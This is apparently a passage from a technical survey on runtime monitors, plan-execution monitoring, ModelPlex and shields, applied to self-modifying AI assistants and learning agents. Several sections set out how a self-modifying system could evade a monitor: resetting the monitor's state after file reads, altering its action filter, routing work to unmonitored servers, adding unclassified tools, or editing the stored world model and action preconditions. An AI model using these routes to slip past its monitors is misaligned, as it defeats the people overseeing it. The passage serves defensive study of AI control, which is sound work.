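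### Monitors that hold back or insert actions

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which are monitors that can stop a program, suppress an action it attempts, or insert actions on its behalf.

Suppose the user requires a log entry immediately after every calendar change. A trace that ends in Change is unacceptable, but adding Log repairs it, so the requirement isn't a safety property. A monitor that can only stop the assistant must either block the first Change, which blocks every useful run, or allow it and risk the assistant crashing before it writes the log.

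An edit automaton suppresses the Change while the assistant continues as if it had succeeded. When the assistant writes the log entry, the automaton releases both actions together. If the assistant never writes the entry, the calendar stays as it was. Schneider's second condition no longer applies, because no one outside sees the unacceptable beginning.

Ligatti and colleagues require that a monitor's visible trace always satisfy the specification and that the monitor leave acceptable traces unchanged. They prove that edit automata can do this for every renewal property, provided that the empty trace is acceptable and an algorithm can check whether a finite trace is acceptable. In a renewal property, an infinite trace is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. The automaton can therefore hold back actions until it reaches the next acceptable beginning, then release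 everything up to that point.

Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as "a run that does anything must eventually perform an audit". The log rule is also a renewal property, though it is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. "Every opened file is eventually closed" is not a renewal property if there are several files, because the assistant might always open the next file before it closes the last one. It would eventually close every file, but at least one would always be open, so an edit automaton would hold back its actions forever.

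Suppression works only if the monitor can keep simulating the action it withholds. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email, where a monitor can't simulate sending a message and then wait for the real reply before deciding whether to send it. A monitor also can't delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens, or insert one that requires a secret key it doesn't have.

Even for an ordinary safety property, an edit automaton can be less disruptive than a monitor that stops the program. It could drop the message to Ann and let the assistant continue its other work. Shields, which a later section covers, replace unsafe actions in a similar way.

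### When a monitor can reach a verdict

Reporting a violation is easier than preventing one, because the monitor only has to detect it. In the deadline example, a monitor can report at the twenty-first second that the reply is late, though it could not have prevented the delay.

In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart define a monitor's verdict as "false" if no continuation of the trace so far satisfies the specification, "true" if every continuation does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. They show how to turn a formula of temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, into a finite automaton that gives its verdict as early as possible. For a collection of specifications from real projects, almost all of these automata had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

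For some specifications, a monitor can reach a final verdict of either true or false. For example, "no Send until the user has logged in" becomes permanently false if a Send occurs before login, and permanently true if the user logs in before any Send.

Other specifications can be neither refuted nor established by a finite trace. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) gives the example "every request is acknowledged". Like any liveness property, it can't be refuted by a finite trace, and it can't be established by one either, because a new request may still go unanswered. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) uses the term "ugly prefix" for a finite trace after which no verdict is possible. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) treats identifying such specifications in advance as a basic problem of the field, because a monitor for one of them would run without ever giving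 useful information. However, Bauer and colleagues prove that monitors can reach verdicts on many specifications that are neither safety properties nor properties that a finite trace can establish for good.

A verdict can also rest on a model of the system, in which case self-modification can make it wrong. In one of Bollig's examples, a system eventually gives one signal, either an all-clear or an error, and then runs forever without giving another. A monitor with a model of this behavior can report "no error will ever occur" as soon as it detects the all-clear. If the system later rewrites itself so that an error can follow an all-clear, the monitor has already given the wrong answer. Bauer and colleagues avoid this problem by basing verdicts on every conceivable continuation, including those that only a successor would produce.

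Knowledge of the system matters most when the monitor can't observe every event. Bollig considers hidden errors that a monitor must infer from visible events. If a warning always follows the error, the monitor eventually detects the error, but the wait can be arbitrarily long unless the delay is bounded. Likewise, a monitor that infers FileRead from a later log entry may detect it only after the assistant has sent its message.

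### What self-modification does to a monitor

Schneider's guarantee holds only if the monitor sees every relevant action, the program can't write to the monitor, and the monitor can stop the program. A self-change doesn't weaken the guarantee if all three conditions remain true.

Rewriting the planner leaves them true, because the planner is outside the trusted base and the automaton's table mentions only actions.

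The monitor misses a new action called Upload, which copies a file to a public website, just as it missed the calendar tool's invitations. The automaton treats Upload as "any other action" and allows it, even in the state "file read". In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) assume a fixed set of observable events, the same for all programs. They note that if an event that matters is missing from that set, no enforcement mechanism can make up for it, however much computing power it has.

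The designer can reduce this risk by replacing the column "any other action" with a list of known harmless actions. Upload then has no entry, and the monitor stops the assistant when it first tries to use the tool. However, the monitor also stops the assistant from using a harmless new tool until it has been classified, which someone other than the assistant must do. The list also doesn't help when a tool reaches the network without producing any action that the monitor detects. Capability tokens, described in a later section, are one way to make every action go through the monitor.

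A successor can also escape the monitor's control by moving work elsewhere. If it hands part of a task to a script on another server, and the monitor can only read that server's log, then a Send that used to be controllable is now only observable, and the monitor can no longer enforce the same specification.

The guarantee no longer holds if the program can write to the monitor. A successor that resets the state to "no file read" after every read can send any data without changing the rest of the monitor. The code that filters out irrelevant actions needs the same protection, because a program that can alter the filter can hide its FileRead. A monitor inserted into the program's own code is especially vulnerable, because replacing that code also removes the checks unless a trusted tool reinserts them into every new version.

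Some changes are safe because the automaton already provides for them. Schneider's automaton for access control stores who has which rights to which objects. Programs can grant and remove rights during the run, but the automaton checks each grant and allows it only from someone with control over the object. Permissions can therefore change any number of times without changing the rule.

### Checking, monitoring and rewriting compared

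Hamlen and colleagues ask what each method could enforce if speed didn't matter. They consider static analysis (their term for a check before execution), monitoring, and rewriting, which changes a program before it runs. The rewritten program must satisfy the specification, and if the original already did, the new program must also behave equivalently to it.

| Method | Specifications it can enforce | Example |
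|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | those that an algorithm can decide for every program | "The program ends within 100 steps." |
| Monitoring | all of these and some undecidable ones | "The program never writes to the disk's boot sector." |
| Rewriting | all of these and some that no monitor can enforce | "The program behaves as if a secret file didn't exist." |

The inclusions leave out one trivial case, the specification that no program satisfies. A static analysis can enforce it by rejecting every program, but a rewriter would have no acceptable program to return.

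Like the boot-sector example, "no Send after FileRead" can be enforced at runtime, even though no algorithm can check it correctly in advance for every program. Suppose a program M neither reads files nor sends messages, and a new program reads a file, runs M and then sends a message. The new program violates the specification if and only if M finishes. An algorithm that judged every such program correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever finishes and which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936. A monitor can enforce the specification without predicting whether M will finish, because it can block the Send when the program attempts it.

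The secret-file example shows that a rewriter can enforce a policy that a monitor can't. To find a violation, a monitor would have to compare the program's behaviour with what it would have done if the file hadn't been there, and Hamlen and colleagues show that no monitor can do this in general. A rewriter can enforce the policy without determining whether the program would violate it. It changes the operation that lists a folder so that the list leaves out the secret file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and programs that would have reacted to it no longer can.

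In Hamlen and colleagues' model, a monitor can enforce every specification that static analysis can, even though it observes only one run, because it can read the program's text at the start and perform the static analysis itself. Real monitors rarely do this. If the two methods get different information, such as source code for one and machine code for the other, each may enforce specifications that the other can't.

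Hamlen and colleagues also correct an earlier result by Mahesh Viswanathan, who had added to Schneider's three conditions the requirement that an algorithm can carry out the test p on finite traces. The resulting class contains exactly those specifications for which an algorithm can detect every violating program in finite time, though the algorithm may run forever on one that complies. Hamlen and colleagues show that this class includes specifications that monitors cannot enforce. For example, "write a log entry before stopping" belongs to it, but a monitor that can only stop the program would break this rule by intervening. They argue that monitors can enforce only those specifications in the class that a rewriter can also enforce.

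The comparison assumes that static analysis must give the right answer for every program. In practice, a check can reject some good programs so that it accepts no bad ones. For example, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program eventually ends, but a check can accept only programs that end within 100 steps, so every accepted program ends. A check before execution can therefore guarantee a liveness property, which a monitor that only stops programs cannot do.

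### A fixed interpreter with changing data

These limits are the same whether or not a program modifies itself, because an interpreter, which is a fixed program, can run the changing instructions as data. The programs that Hamlen and colleagues study can simulate other programs, so their results already cover code created during a run.

However, self-modification makes the text less informative. Suppose the assistant's fixed part is a loop that reads the next rule from a file and follows it. A checker that sees only this loop has to allow for every possible rule, including one that reads a file and then sends a message, so it must reject the assistant. If the checker also sees the rules, it can examine what they do, but its verdict holds only until the assistant changes them.

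New rules may also depend on information that doesn't exist yet, such as a correction the user will make next week. A check at the start would have to cover every rule the assistant might write in response, while a check at each rewrite only has to cover the new rule.

### The argument from Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general version of Turing's result. He showed that if a property concerns only what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 instructions.

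*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives a detailed version of the argument that nobody can verify a self-modifying system. A function Φ takes the text of the current program and returns the text of its successor. Φ preserves a program's status if the successor is safe exactly when the current program is. Whether it does so is a property of what the current program computes, as long as Φ treats programs with the same behaviour alike. If Φ preserves the status of some programs but not others, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether its status is preserved.

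Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will have a safe successor. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which also covers programs that are unsafe to begin with. In the paper's own example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and Φ produces a successor that answers only the input 0. Every safe program then has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm that always replies "unsafe" is correct for every safe program.

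For the assistant's specification, though, the conclusion is correct. A planner might run some computation M and, if M finishes, read the calendar and stop. It never sends anything, so it is safe whatever M does. If it then modifies itself to send a summary after every FileRead, the new version violates the specification if and only if M finishes. No algorithm can decide for every M whether it finishes.

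The argument rules out a single algorithm that gives the right answer for all programs, but a checker can still verify a proof that someone supplies for one program. If M is a loop that plainly never ends, a short invariant proves it, and the checker can confirm the proof and accept the successor. If M counts to ten and finishes, no valid proof of safety exists, and the checker rejects any that is offered. If nobody knows whether M finishes, nobody has a proof to supply, and the old planner stays in place. Hamlen and colleagues make the same point about proof-carrying code, where some specifications that are undecidable for code alone are decidable for pairs of code and proof.

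The checker also rejects some safe changes, either because nobody finds a proof of their safety or because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no proof exists in the logic that the checker uses. The new version must also wait until the check is complete because, as Gumbau Mezquita points out, a system that starts it earlier acts unchecked in the meantime.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can check a fixed system and that supplying proofs keeps its work manageable, but objects that repeated checks are not guaranteed to be correct in general. This would be a problem for a verifier that had to work out every answer itself. But if the specification and the description of the tools are right, a sound proof checker never accepts an unsafe successor, though it may reject a safe one.

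The paper also claims that a system's safety can be certified permanently only if its behaviour has stopped changing. The monitored assistant is a counterexample if it can't alter its monitor or its set of actions. Its planner can keep changing forever, and one argument about the automaton covers every successor. Gumbau Mezquita says the theorem doesn't apply when the permitted changes are restricted, as they are here, and counts the restriction as a loss of generality. The assistant does lose the ability to send messages after reading files, but its planner can still run any computation.

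Another theorem in the paper is about verifiers that only observe a system's behavior on finitely many inputs. Someone who knows which inputs the verifier will try can build a system that behaves well on those and badly on all others, and can repeat this for every successor. This is a serious problem for anyone who approves self-changes by testing them, but it doesn't affect a proof checker, which reads the program's text. For example, the loop invariant for the assistant's reminders covered address lists of every length, and none had to be tested.

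If nobody can supply a proof for a successor, the system can rewrite the successor's code and prove an easier statement, as producers of proof-carrying code do when they add a runtime check. A gate could insert the security automaton into the new planner's code. The proof then only has to show that every FileRead and every Send passes through the inserted code and that the planner can't change that code. It doesn't have to settle whether M finishes.

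## Watching the assumptions of a plan that was checked in advance

A system can also use a check and a monitor on the same plan. The check establishes that the plan reaches its goal if certain facts hold, and the monitor tests whether they still hold while the plan runs. The Stanford Research Institute built such a system around 1971 for its wheeled robot Shakey. A planner called STRIPS worked out sequences of actions, and an executor called PLANEX supervised them.

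### Running a plan forward and backward

STRIPS describes an action by its preconditions (what must be true before it), an add list (facts it makes true) and a delete list (facts it makes false), as Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) explain in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*. To validate a plan forward, a validator starts from the initial facts and goes through the actions in order. At each action, it checks the preconditions, removes the facts on the delete list and inserts those on the add list. The plan is valid if no precondition fails and the goal holds at the end.

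Suppose the user wants the assistant to invite Ann to a meeting on Tuesday at ten, put the meeting in the calendar, and attach the notes from last time to the entry. The assistant plans these three actions. It can see in the calendar program whether the slot is free, without opening a file.

| Step | Requires | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Send the invitation | no file read | Ann invited | nothing |
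| 2. FileRead the notes | notes exist | notes loaded | no file read |
| 3. AddMeeting | notes loaded, slot free | meeting entered | slot free |

At the start, no file has been read, the notes exist and the slot is free. Each action's preconditions then hold when the plan reaches it, and the run ends with Ann invited and the meeting entered. If the assistant read the notes first, validation would fail at the Send, because the FileRead would have deleted "no file read", which Send requires. Plan validation therefore enforces the specification when it is written into the preconditions of Send.

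The backward calculation starts from the goal and finds what must be true before each step for the rest of the plan to work. Let Kᵢ be the set of conditions that must hold before step i. It contains the preconditions of step i and everything in Kᵢ₊₁ that step i doesn't add. Step i must not delete anything in Kᵢ₊₁.

| Point in the plan | Condition for the rest to reach the goal |
|---|---|
| After step 3 (K₄, the goal) | Ann invited, meeting entered |
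| Before step 3 (K₃) | Ann invited, notes loaded, slot free |
| Before step 2 (K₂) | Ann invited, notes exist, slot free |
| Before step 1 (K₁) | no file read, notes exist, slot free |

For example, AddMeeting makes "meeting entered" true, so K₃ doesn't include that condition. K₃ still includes "Ann invited", along with the two preconditions of AddMeeting. The free slot is also in K₁ and K₂, although only the last action uses it.

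*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) calls these conditions kernel models, or kernels. If a kernel holds and every action has its described effects, the remaining steps will complete the task.

### Turning the conditions into a monitor

Before every action, PLANEX looks for a kernel that is true, starting with the goal and working backward. If the goal holds, it stops and reports success. If Kᵢ is the first true kernel it finds, it executes step i and searches again. If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

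When nothing unexpected happens, the executor runs the steps in order. If the user has already invited Ann by phone, K₂ is true at the start and the executor skips the Send. If the FileRead fails because of a network error, K₃ stays false and K₂ stays true, so the executor tries the FileRead again.

Now suppose a colleague books Tuesday at ten just after the assistant has read the notes. No kernel is true now, so the system has to replan. STRIPS treats each kernel as a possible goal, because one or two extra actions are often enough to get back to the old plan. Moving the colleague's booking would make K₃ true again. The assistant can no longer invite Ann to a different time, because Send requires "no file read" and no action restores that condition.

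Several kernels share the same facts, so PLANEX stores the plan as a triangle table to avoid testing a fact twice. Each fact appears in the row of the step that needs it and the column of the step that adds it.

| Needed by | True at the start | Added by Send | Added by FileRead | Added by AddMeeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | no file read | | | |
| FileRead | notes exist | | | |
| AddMeeting | slot free | | notes loaded | |
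| Goal | | Ann invited | | meeting entered |

K₃ covers the rows from AddMeeting downward and only the columns for facts that exist before AddMeeting runs. These cells contain "slot free", "notes loaded" and "Ann invited", as before. If the slot is taken, a single test rules out K₁, K₂ and K₃.

Fikes traces an expected run in which the robot must push three boxes together. The robot's model of its surroundings has one box in the wrong place, leaves out another and shows a closed door as open. On its way to the first box, the robot bumps into the omitted box, photographs it and adds it to the model. PLANEX repeats the action with a new route. The robot then finds that the first box is already next to the second, so PLANEX skips the push. At the closed door no kernel is true, so STRIPS plans a detour through a third room. After the detour, the last step of the original plan completes the task.

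Fikes and colleagues later made the stored plans more flexible by replacing particular doors, rooms and boxes with parameters. If a door is locked, PLANEX may then be able to repeat part of the plan through another room without calling STRIPS.

The search doesn't limit how many times the executor can repeat an action. If the notes are on a server that stays down, K₂ remains true and the executor keeps trying to read them. Repetition can also do harm. If the invitation goes out but the assistant never gets the confirmation, "Ann invited" stays false in its model, so the assistant sends another.

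### Plans with proofs

Forward validation is quick, but its result is only as reliable as the validator. In *Proof-Carrying Plans*, Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick (2020) make this step more rigorous by treating a valid plan as a theorem, building on a 2019 paper by Christopher Schwaab and co-authors. Hill and colleagues note that even well-understood planning algorithms can produce incorrect plans and that nobody had fully verified a mainstream planner.

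In their logic, Γ ⊢ {P} ⇝ {Q} | f means that, given the action descriptions Γ, the plan f leads from state P to state Q. One rule takes a single action from Γ. Another joins two plans if the first ends in the state where the second begins. A third, the frame rule, preserves facts that an action doesn't affect. In the assistant's plan, the frame rule keeps "slot free" true through the Send and the FileRead.

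Hill and colleagues wrote the logic in Agda, a programming language whose type checker also checks proofs. A plan becomes a function that takes a state satisfying P and returns one satisfying Q, and Agda rejects the function if the proof has a gap. The proved plan can then run as an ordinary program. They also proved in Agda that the logic is sound, meaning any plan it accepts leads from P to Q under the standard interpretation of planning languages.

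As with proof-carrying code, the planner doesn't have to be reliable. But the proof assumes Γ. If the calendar tool starts to behave differently, the proof is still valid for the old description but no longer covers what the tool does. A proof-carrying plan replaces the validator but still needs a runtime monitor like PLANEX.

### ModelPlex: testing whether the model still fits

Lists of facts work well for describing files and boxes, but less well for quantities that change continuously, such as the water level in a tank. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts from a safety proof about a model of a system with such quantities and derives a monitor that tests whether the real system still fits the model.

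The main example is a tank whose level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures x and sets the flow f, which is negative when the tank drains. In the model, the controller can choose any flow with −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε. After t seconds the level is x + f·t. Since t is at most ε, even the largest permitted inflow brings it to at most x + (m − x) = m. The model also assumes that the level can't fall below zero, because an empty tank has nothing left to drain. So if the level is between 0 and m at the start of a cycle, it is still in that range at the end.

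The monitor compares two successive measurements, x₀ and x₁, taken t seconds apart:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x₀)/ε, and x₁ = x₀ + f·t, and x₀ ≥ 0, x₁ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

The inequality for f checks the controller's choice, the equation checks whether the water level changed as the model predicts, and the limits on t check whether the controller ran on time. A theorem prover derives the condition from the model and proves that the safety result applies to the actual run as long as the condition holds. Watching only for x > m would be useless because the tank would already have overflowed.

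ModelPlex can test the controller's choice before the valves move, and it replaces a forbidden command with a fallback action already proved safe, such as draining the tank. It can test the equation for the water only at the next measurement, which may be too late. Suppose m = 1, the level is 0.6 and ε is 2 seconds, so the controller may choose an inflow of 0.2. If a faulty valve adds another 0.05, the level can reach 0.6 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.1 before the next measurement.

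ModelPlex therefore also has a prediction monitor, which allows for deviations up to an assumed size δ. For the tank, it requires f ≤ (m − x)/ε − δ. With δ = 0.05, the largest permitted inflow is 0.15, and the faulty valve then brings the level to exactly 1. If the real system can deviate from the model without limit, no fallback can guarantee safety.

Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank with a maximum level of 1 and a controller that ran every two seconds. At 4 seconds the controller chose an unsafe inflow. The monitor rejected it, and the fallback drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds the tank received an extra inflow of 0.05 that was not in the model. The monitor detected it at 14 seconds and triggered the fallback again, and the level stayed below the maximum. A monitor that checked only the controller's choices would have missed this disturbance. The simulation didn't include the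 prediction monitor, so the tank stayed safe the second time only because the disturbance was small.

They also derived monitors for larger models. The safety proof for a collision-avoiding ground robot has 3,350 steps, but the monitor for the robot's controller is a formula with only 108 operators and took about 23 seconds to derive.

Real sensors are too imprecise for the equation x₁ = x₀ + f·t to hold exactly, so Mitsch and Platzer also give a tank model with bounded errors in the sensor, the valve and the clock. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state the sensors only partly measure. Frequent alarms suggest that the model needs revision, a problem that also arises with shields.

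*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) stresses that the monitors safeguard the decisions of an unverified controller. The controller can therefore rewrite itself any number of times. The trusted base consists of the sensors, the monitor, the fallback and the theorem prover. The project described in *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* reduced the need to trust the prover by building a verified checker for its exported proofs.

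### The gap between check and use

A condition can be true when the executor tests it and false by the time the action runs. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In the classic case, a privileged program checks that a user may access the file at a path and then opens that path. Between the check and the opening, an attacker redirects the path to another file.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for such gaps in 66 simulated banking, travel and office tasks for agents based on language models. In 56 of them, one tool call reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged, which creates an opportunity for error but not necessarily a failure. Their three defences together reduced the share of executed runs with such a gap from 12% to 8%. One defence merges two tool calls into one, which cut the time between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds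 in a test.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured failures in ten open-source agents that operate a web browser. In one case, the user asks for a ticket if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it and $700 by the time the agent clicks. All ten agents failed this case, and seven failed all 14 cases in the study, five of which used real websites.

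Jiang and colleagues then gave one of these agents a monitor that records changes to the page while the agent plans and cancels the action if it finds any. With each case run ten times, the number of failed cases fell from 14 to none. A written warning to watch for page changes had no effect. The monitor shortened the gap between checking the page and acting on it from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds, but could not eliminate it, because browsers offer no single operation that both tests a page and clicks on it.

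An agent that cancels its plan after any change will stop even when an advertisement refreshes. Kernels avoid this because they contain only facts that the rest of the plan uses. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) compares tracking the whole state with tracking only the facts relevant to the decision, using scripted cases. Both methods caught all 15 outdated approvals. In a stress test, the whole-state version cancelled approvals needlessly five times and the selective version never did. The researchers wrote the rules and the cases themselves, so the numbers don't show how often these outcomes would occur in practice.

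#### How long an approval stays valid

Language models take long enough to check an action that their approval can be out of date by the time they give it, even without an attacker. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) replayed decisions from five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. Of the actions that were acceptable when checked, between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer acceptable eight simulation steps later.

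One remedy is to estimate how long each approval will last by dividing the distance to the limit by the recent rate of change. Suppose packet loss in a network must stay below 0.10, is now 0.06 and has been rising by 0.01 per step. The approval then lasts for four steps, after which the system uses a fallback. This rule cut the share of expired approvals to between 0 and 1.8%. The estimate can still be wrong if a sudden jump crosses the limit earlier.

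When a person has to approve an action, hours may pass between the check and the execution. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties each approval to the state in which someone gave it and lets the agent use it only once. If a manager approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval lapses. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) considers two agents that share a budget. While one waits for approval, the other may spend the money, so the system must either reserve the amount or check the budget again when the approval arrives.

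#### Changed tools and changed planners

The tools a plan relies on can also change after the plan is approved. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and public registries list the servers that offer them. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) measured how often these listings changed over 89 days. According to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), the study covered 19,099 servers, and only 8.6% of them had their descriptions rewritten.

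That figure doesn't show how often the tools changed. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) notes that the registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, so it doesn't record changes in what a tool does. *ProbeID* (2026) tested tools by repeating the same requests over several weeks. Seven tools behaved differently from day 22 onward, although every server still reported the same version number. In a separate experiment with tools that turned malicious after approval, a check at the time of use reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

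The planner may change between the check and the run. Suppose an assistant's plan includes the step "invite the usual people". The plan might pass the check while the assistant's rules define those people as Ann and Bob, then run after the assistant has added an outsider to the list. The plan's text is the same, so an approval bound to its exact bytes would still match. To prevent this, the approved plan must either name the people to invite or include the version of the rules among its conditions.

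### Which self-changes these monitors detect

PLANEX detects a change in an action's effects if the plan depends on those effects. Suppose the assistant rewrites its calendar tool so that AddMeeting saves only a draft. "Meeting entered" then stays false, and PLANEX doesn't report success. But if the new tool enters the meeting and also publishes the attached notes, every kernel comes true as expected and PLANEX doesn't detect the change.

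ModelPlex applies a stricter test because it compares the whole change between two measurements with what the model predicts. It would detect an unexpected change in any quantity the model includes, but such a monitor would still miss the published notes unless its model had a variable for them.

Neither method detects a changed goal. PLANEX takes its last kernel from the original task, so if the user moves the meeting to Wednesday during the run, PLANEX completes the Tuesday plan and reports success. If the assistant adopts a different goal and makes a new plan, the new kernels test only whether the assistant is on course for the new goal. The tank's monitor likewise accepts a controller that keeps the tank almost empty, because its condition rules out only unsafe levels.

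The specification "no Send after FileRead" still holds when the goal changes, because every plan has to meet the preconditions of Send, but it is no longer guaranteed if the action descriptions change. If the assistant can delete "no file read" from the preconditions of Send, the validator will accept plans that violate the specification, and the kernels computed from those plans will no longer include that condition.

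PLANEX tests kernels against its stored model of the world, which is why Fikes's robot set off for a closed door. An assistant that can edit that model can make any precondition appear to hold, so the stored facts need the same protection as a monitor's state.

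## Shields for agents that learn

A monitor can enforce "no Send after FileRead" at the last moment, because blocking the Send prevents the harm. Waiting that long doesn't work for a robot that may run out of power far from its charger, because stopping it when the battery is nearly empty still leaves it stranded. The monitor has to intervene while the robot has enough charge to get back.

A shield is a monitor that forbids or replaces unsafe actions. Its designer computes in advance, from a model of the environment, which actions are unsafe in each situation. Most research on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a reward after each one and adjusts its policy to earn more. The agent has to try actions to learn what they do, so it will sometimes try harmful ones. A designer can penalise harmful actions, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025)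 point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that penalties do not guarantee safe behaviour, even once the agent has stopped exploring.

### A game against the environment

Suppose a robot is d steps from its charger and has b units of charge. On each turn it moves one step outward or back, which uses 1 unit of charge. At the charger it recharges to 6 units. The specification is that the battery must never be empty away from the charger.

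To find the safe states, the designer starts with the unsafe ones, where b = 0 and d ≥ 1, and works backwards. At distance 2 with 1 unit left, a step in either direction leads to an unsafe state, so the designer marks this state unsafe too. At distance 3 with 2 units left, a step back leads to the state just marked and a step outward leads to a worse one, so this state is also unsafe. The designer repeats this until there are no new states to mark. The remaining safe states are those with b ≥ d, where the robot has enough charge to go straight home.

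A step outward takes the robot to distance d + 1 with b − 1 units of charge. The new state is safe if b − 1 ≥ d + 1, so the shield allows the step when b ≥ d + 2. It allows a step back from every safe state, because distance and charge both fall by 1. Starting with 6 units, the robot can go three steps out, where it has 3 units left and must turn around.

The robot's moves always have the same result, but in other cases the environment often affects the outcome too. Könighofer and colleagues describe a drone that flies between buildings in a southwest wind. In one cell beside a building, the wind can push the drone into the building whether it flies north or east, so the cell is dangerous even though the drone might get through.

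The calculation treats the environment as an opponent in a game. The algorithm marks a state as dangerous if, for every action the agent could take, some response of the environment leads to an unsafe state or one already marked. It repeats this until it finds no more such states, which takes time proportional to the size of the model. The shield then allows an action only if no response leads to a marked state. Every unmarked state has at least one such action, so an agent that starts in an unmarked state can always stay in unmarked states.

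*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to learning agents. It builds the game from two automata, one for the specification and one for a rough model of the environment. In one example, a tank must stay below 100 litres, an open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. If the valve opens at 93, at most 6 more litres can enter before it may close again, which brings the tank to 99.

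Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield prevents every violation of the specification in any environment that fits the model. They also prove that it blocks an action only if, in some such environment, the agent might then violate the specification whatever it did next. The shield is computed by solving a game that counts as won if the real environment departs from the model, so the shield guarantees nothing after that point.

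### Offering safe actions or correcting a choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. At distance 2 with 3 units of charge, a pre-shield would offer the robot only the step back. A post-shield would make the robot step back if it chose to go outward.

Könighofer and colleagues compare pre-shields and post-shields. A pre-shield leaves the final decision to the learner, but the learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions, which versions of several common algorithms can do. A post-shield is easier to add because it overwrites the learner's choice. However, it can slow exploration, and the learner may credit a reward to an action that was never carried out. If no safe action exists, neither kind works, and the designer has to relax the specification.

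Control engineers use a similar design called the Simplex architecture, in which a dependable controller supervises an unreliable one. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) traces shielding back to it. For the robot, the backup controller would drive home, and a switch would give it control as soon as another step outward would leave too little charge to get back. As with ModelPlex, the main controller can keep changing.

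### Experiments in simulated worlds

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, the water tank and a game like Pac-Man. Each shield took less than seven seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded Pac-Man player cleared the maze from the first episode onward. Shielded and unshielded learners both found an optimal policy for the water tank, but the shielded ones needed much less time. All of these environments were small, though, and in the grid worlds the shield had an exact model of its surroundings.

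The demonstrations in the 2025 review are also simulations. In one, a drone delivers packages while a second drone may try to hit it. The shielded learner never collided and learned in a fraction of the time taken by the unshielded one, which earned about as much reward in the end but only after many collisions. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far larger ones. Researchers first used shielded learning in computer games and have only recently extended it to robots and self-driving cars.

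The review also lists cases where a shield doesn't help. A shield can keep a car out of every state that the model labels "collision", but it can't ensure that the car's vision system recognises an obstacle. It can also make learning worse, because an agent may learn something useful from unsafe states.

### What happens when the robot changes itself

The charger robot can relearn its policy any number of times. The rule b ≥ d + 2 always leaves enough charge to get home, whether the new policy delivers parcels or moves at random, because the calculation behind the rule does not depend on the policy.

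Now suppose the robot changes its motor settings to move faster, and each step then uses 2 units. Getting home takes 2d units, and a step outward is safe only if b ≥ 2d + 4.

| Distance | Charge to get home (cost 1) | Charge to step outward (cost 1) | Charge to get home (cost 2) | Charge to step outward (cost 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
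| 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

At distance 1 with 3 units, the robot has enough charge to get home whether each step uses 1 unit or 2. The old shield also allows a step outward, because 3 ≥ 1 + 2. That step takes the robot to distance 2 with 1 unit left, and it now needs 4 to get home. The shield allowed this because its rule came from a model that no longer describes the robot, even though the robot never modified the shield and the shield applied its rule correctly.

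A new action can cause the same problem. Suppose the robot learns to jump two cells for 2 units, and the software that reports its actions to the shield labels a jump as an ordinary step. From distance 1 with 3 units, the shield lets the robot jump to distance 3, where it has 1 unit left. A shield therefore needs everything Schneider's monitors need, including a complete view of the relevant actions, plus a correct model.

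The designer could allow for the faster motor from the start by letting the environment determine whether each step uses 1 or 2 units of charge. This shield would remain valid after the change. But the robot could then go only one step from its charger instead of three, even while each step still used 1 unit. To avoid this loss, researchers have developed shields that adjust during operation.

### Tightening a bound with measurements

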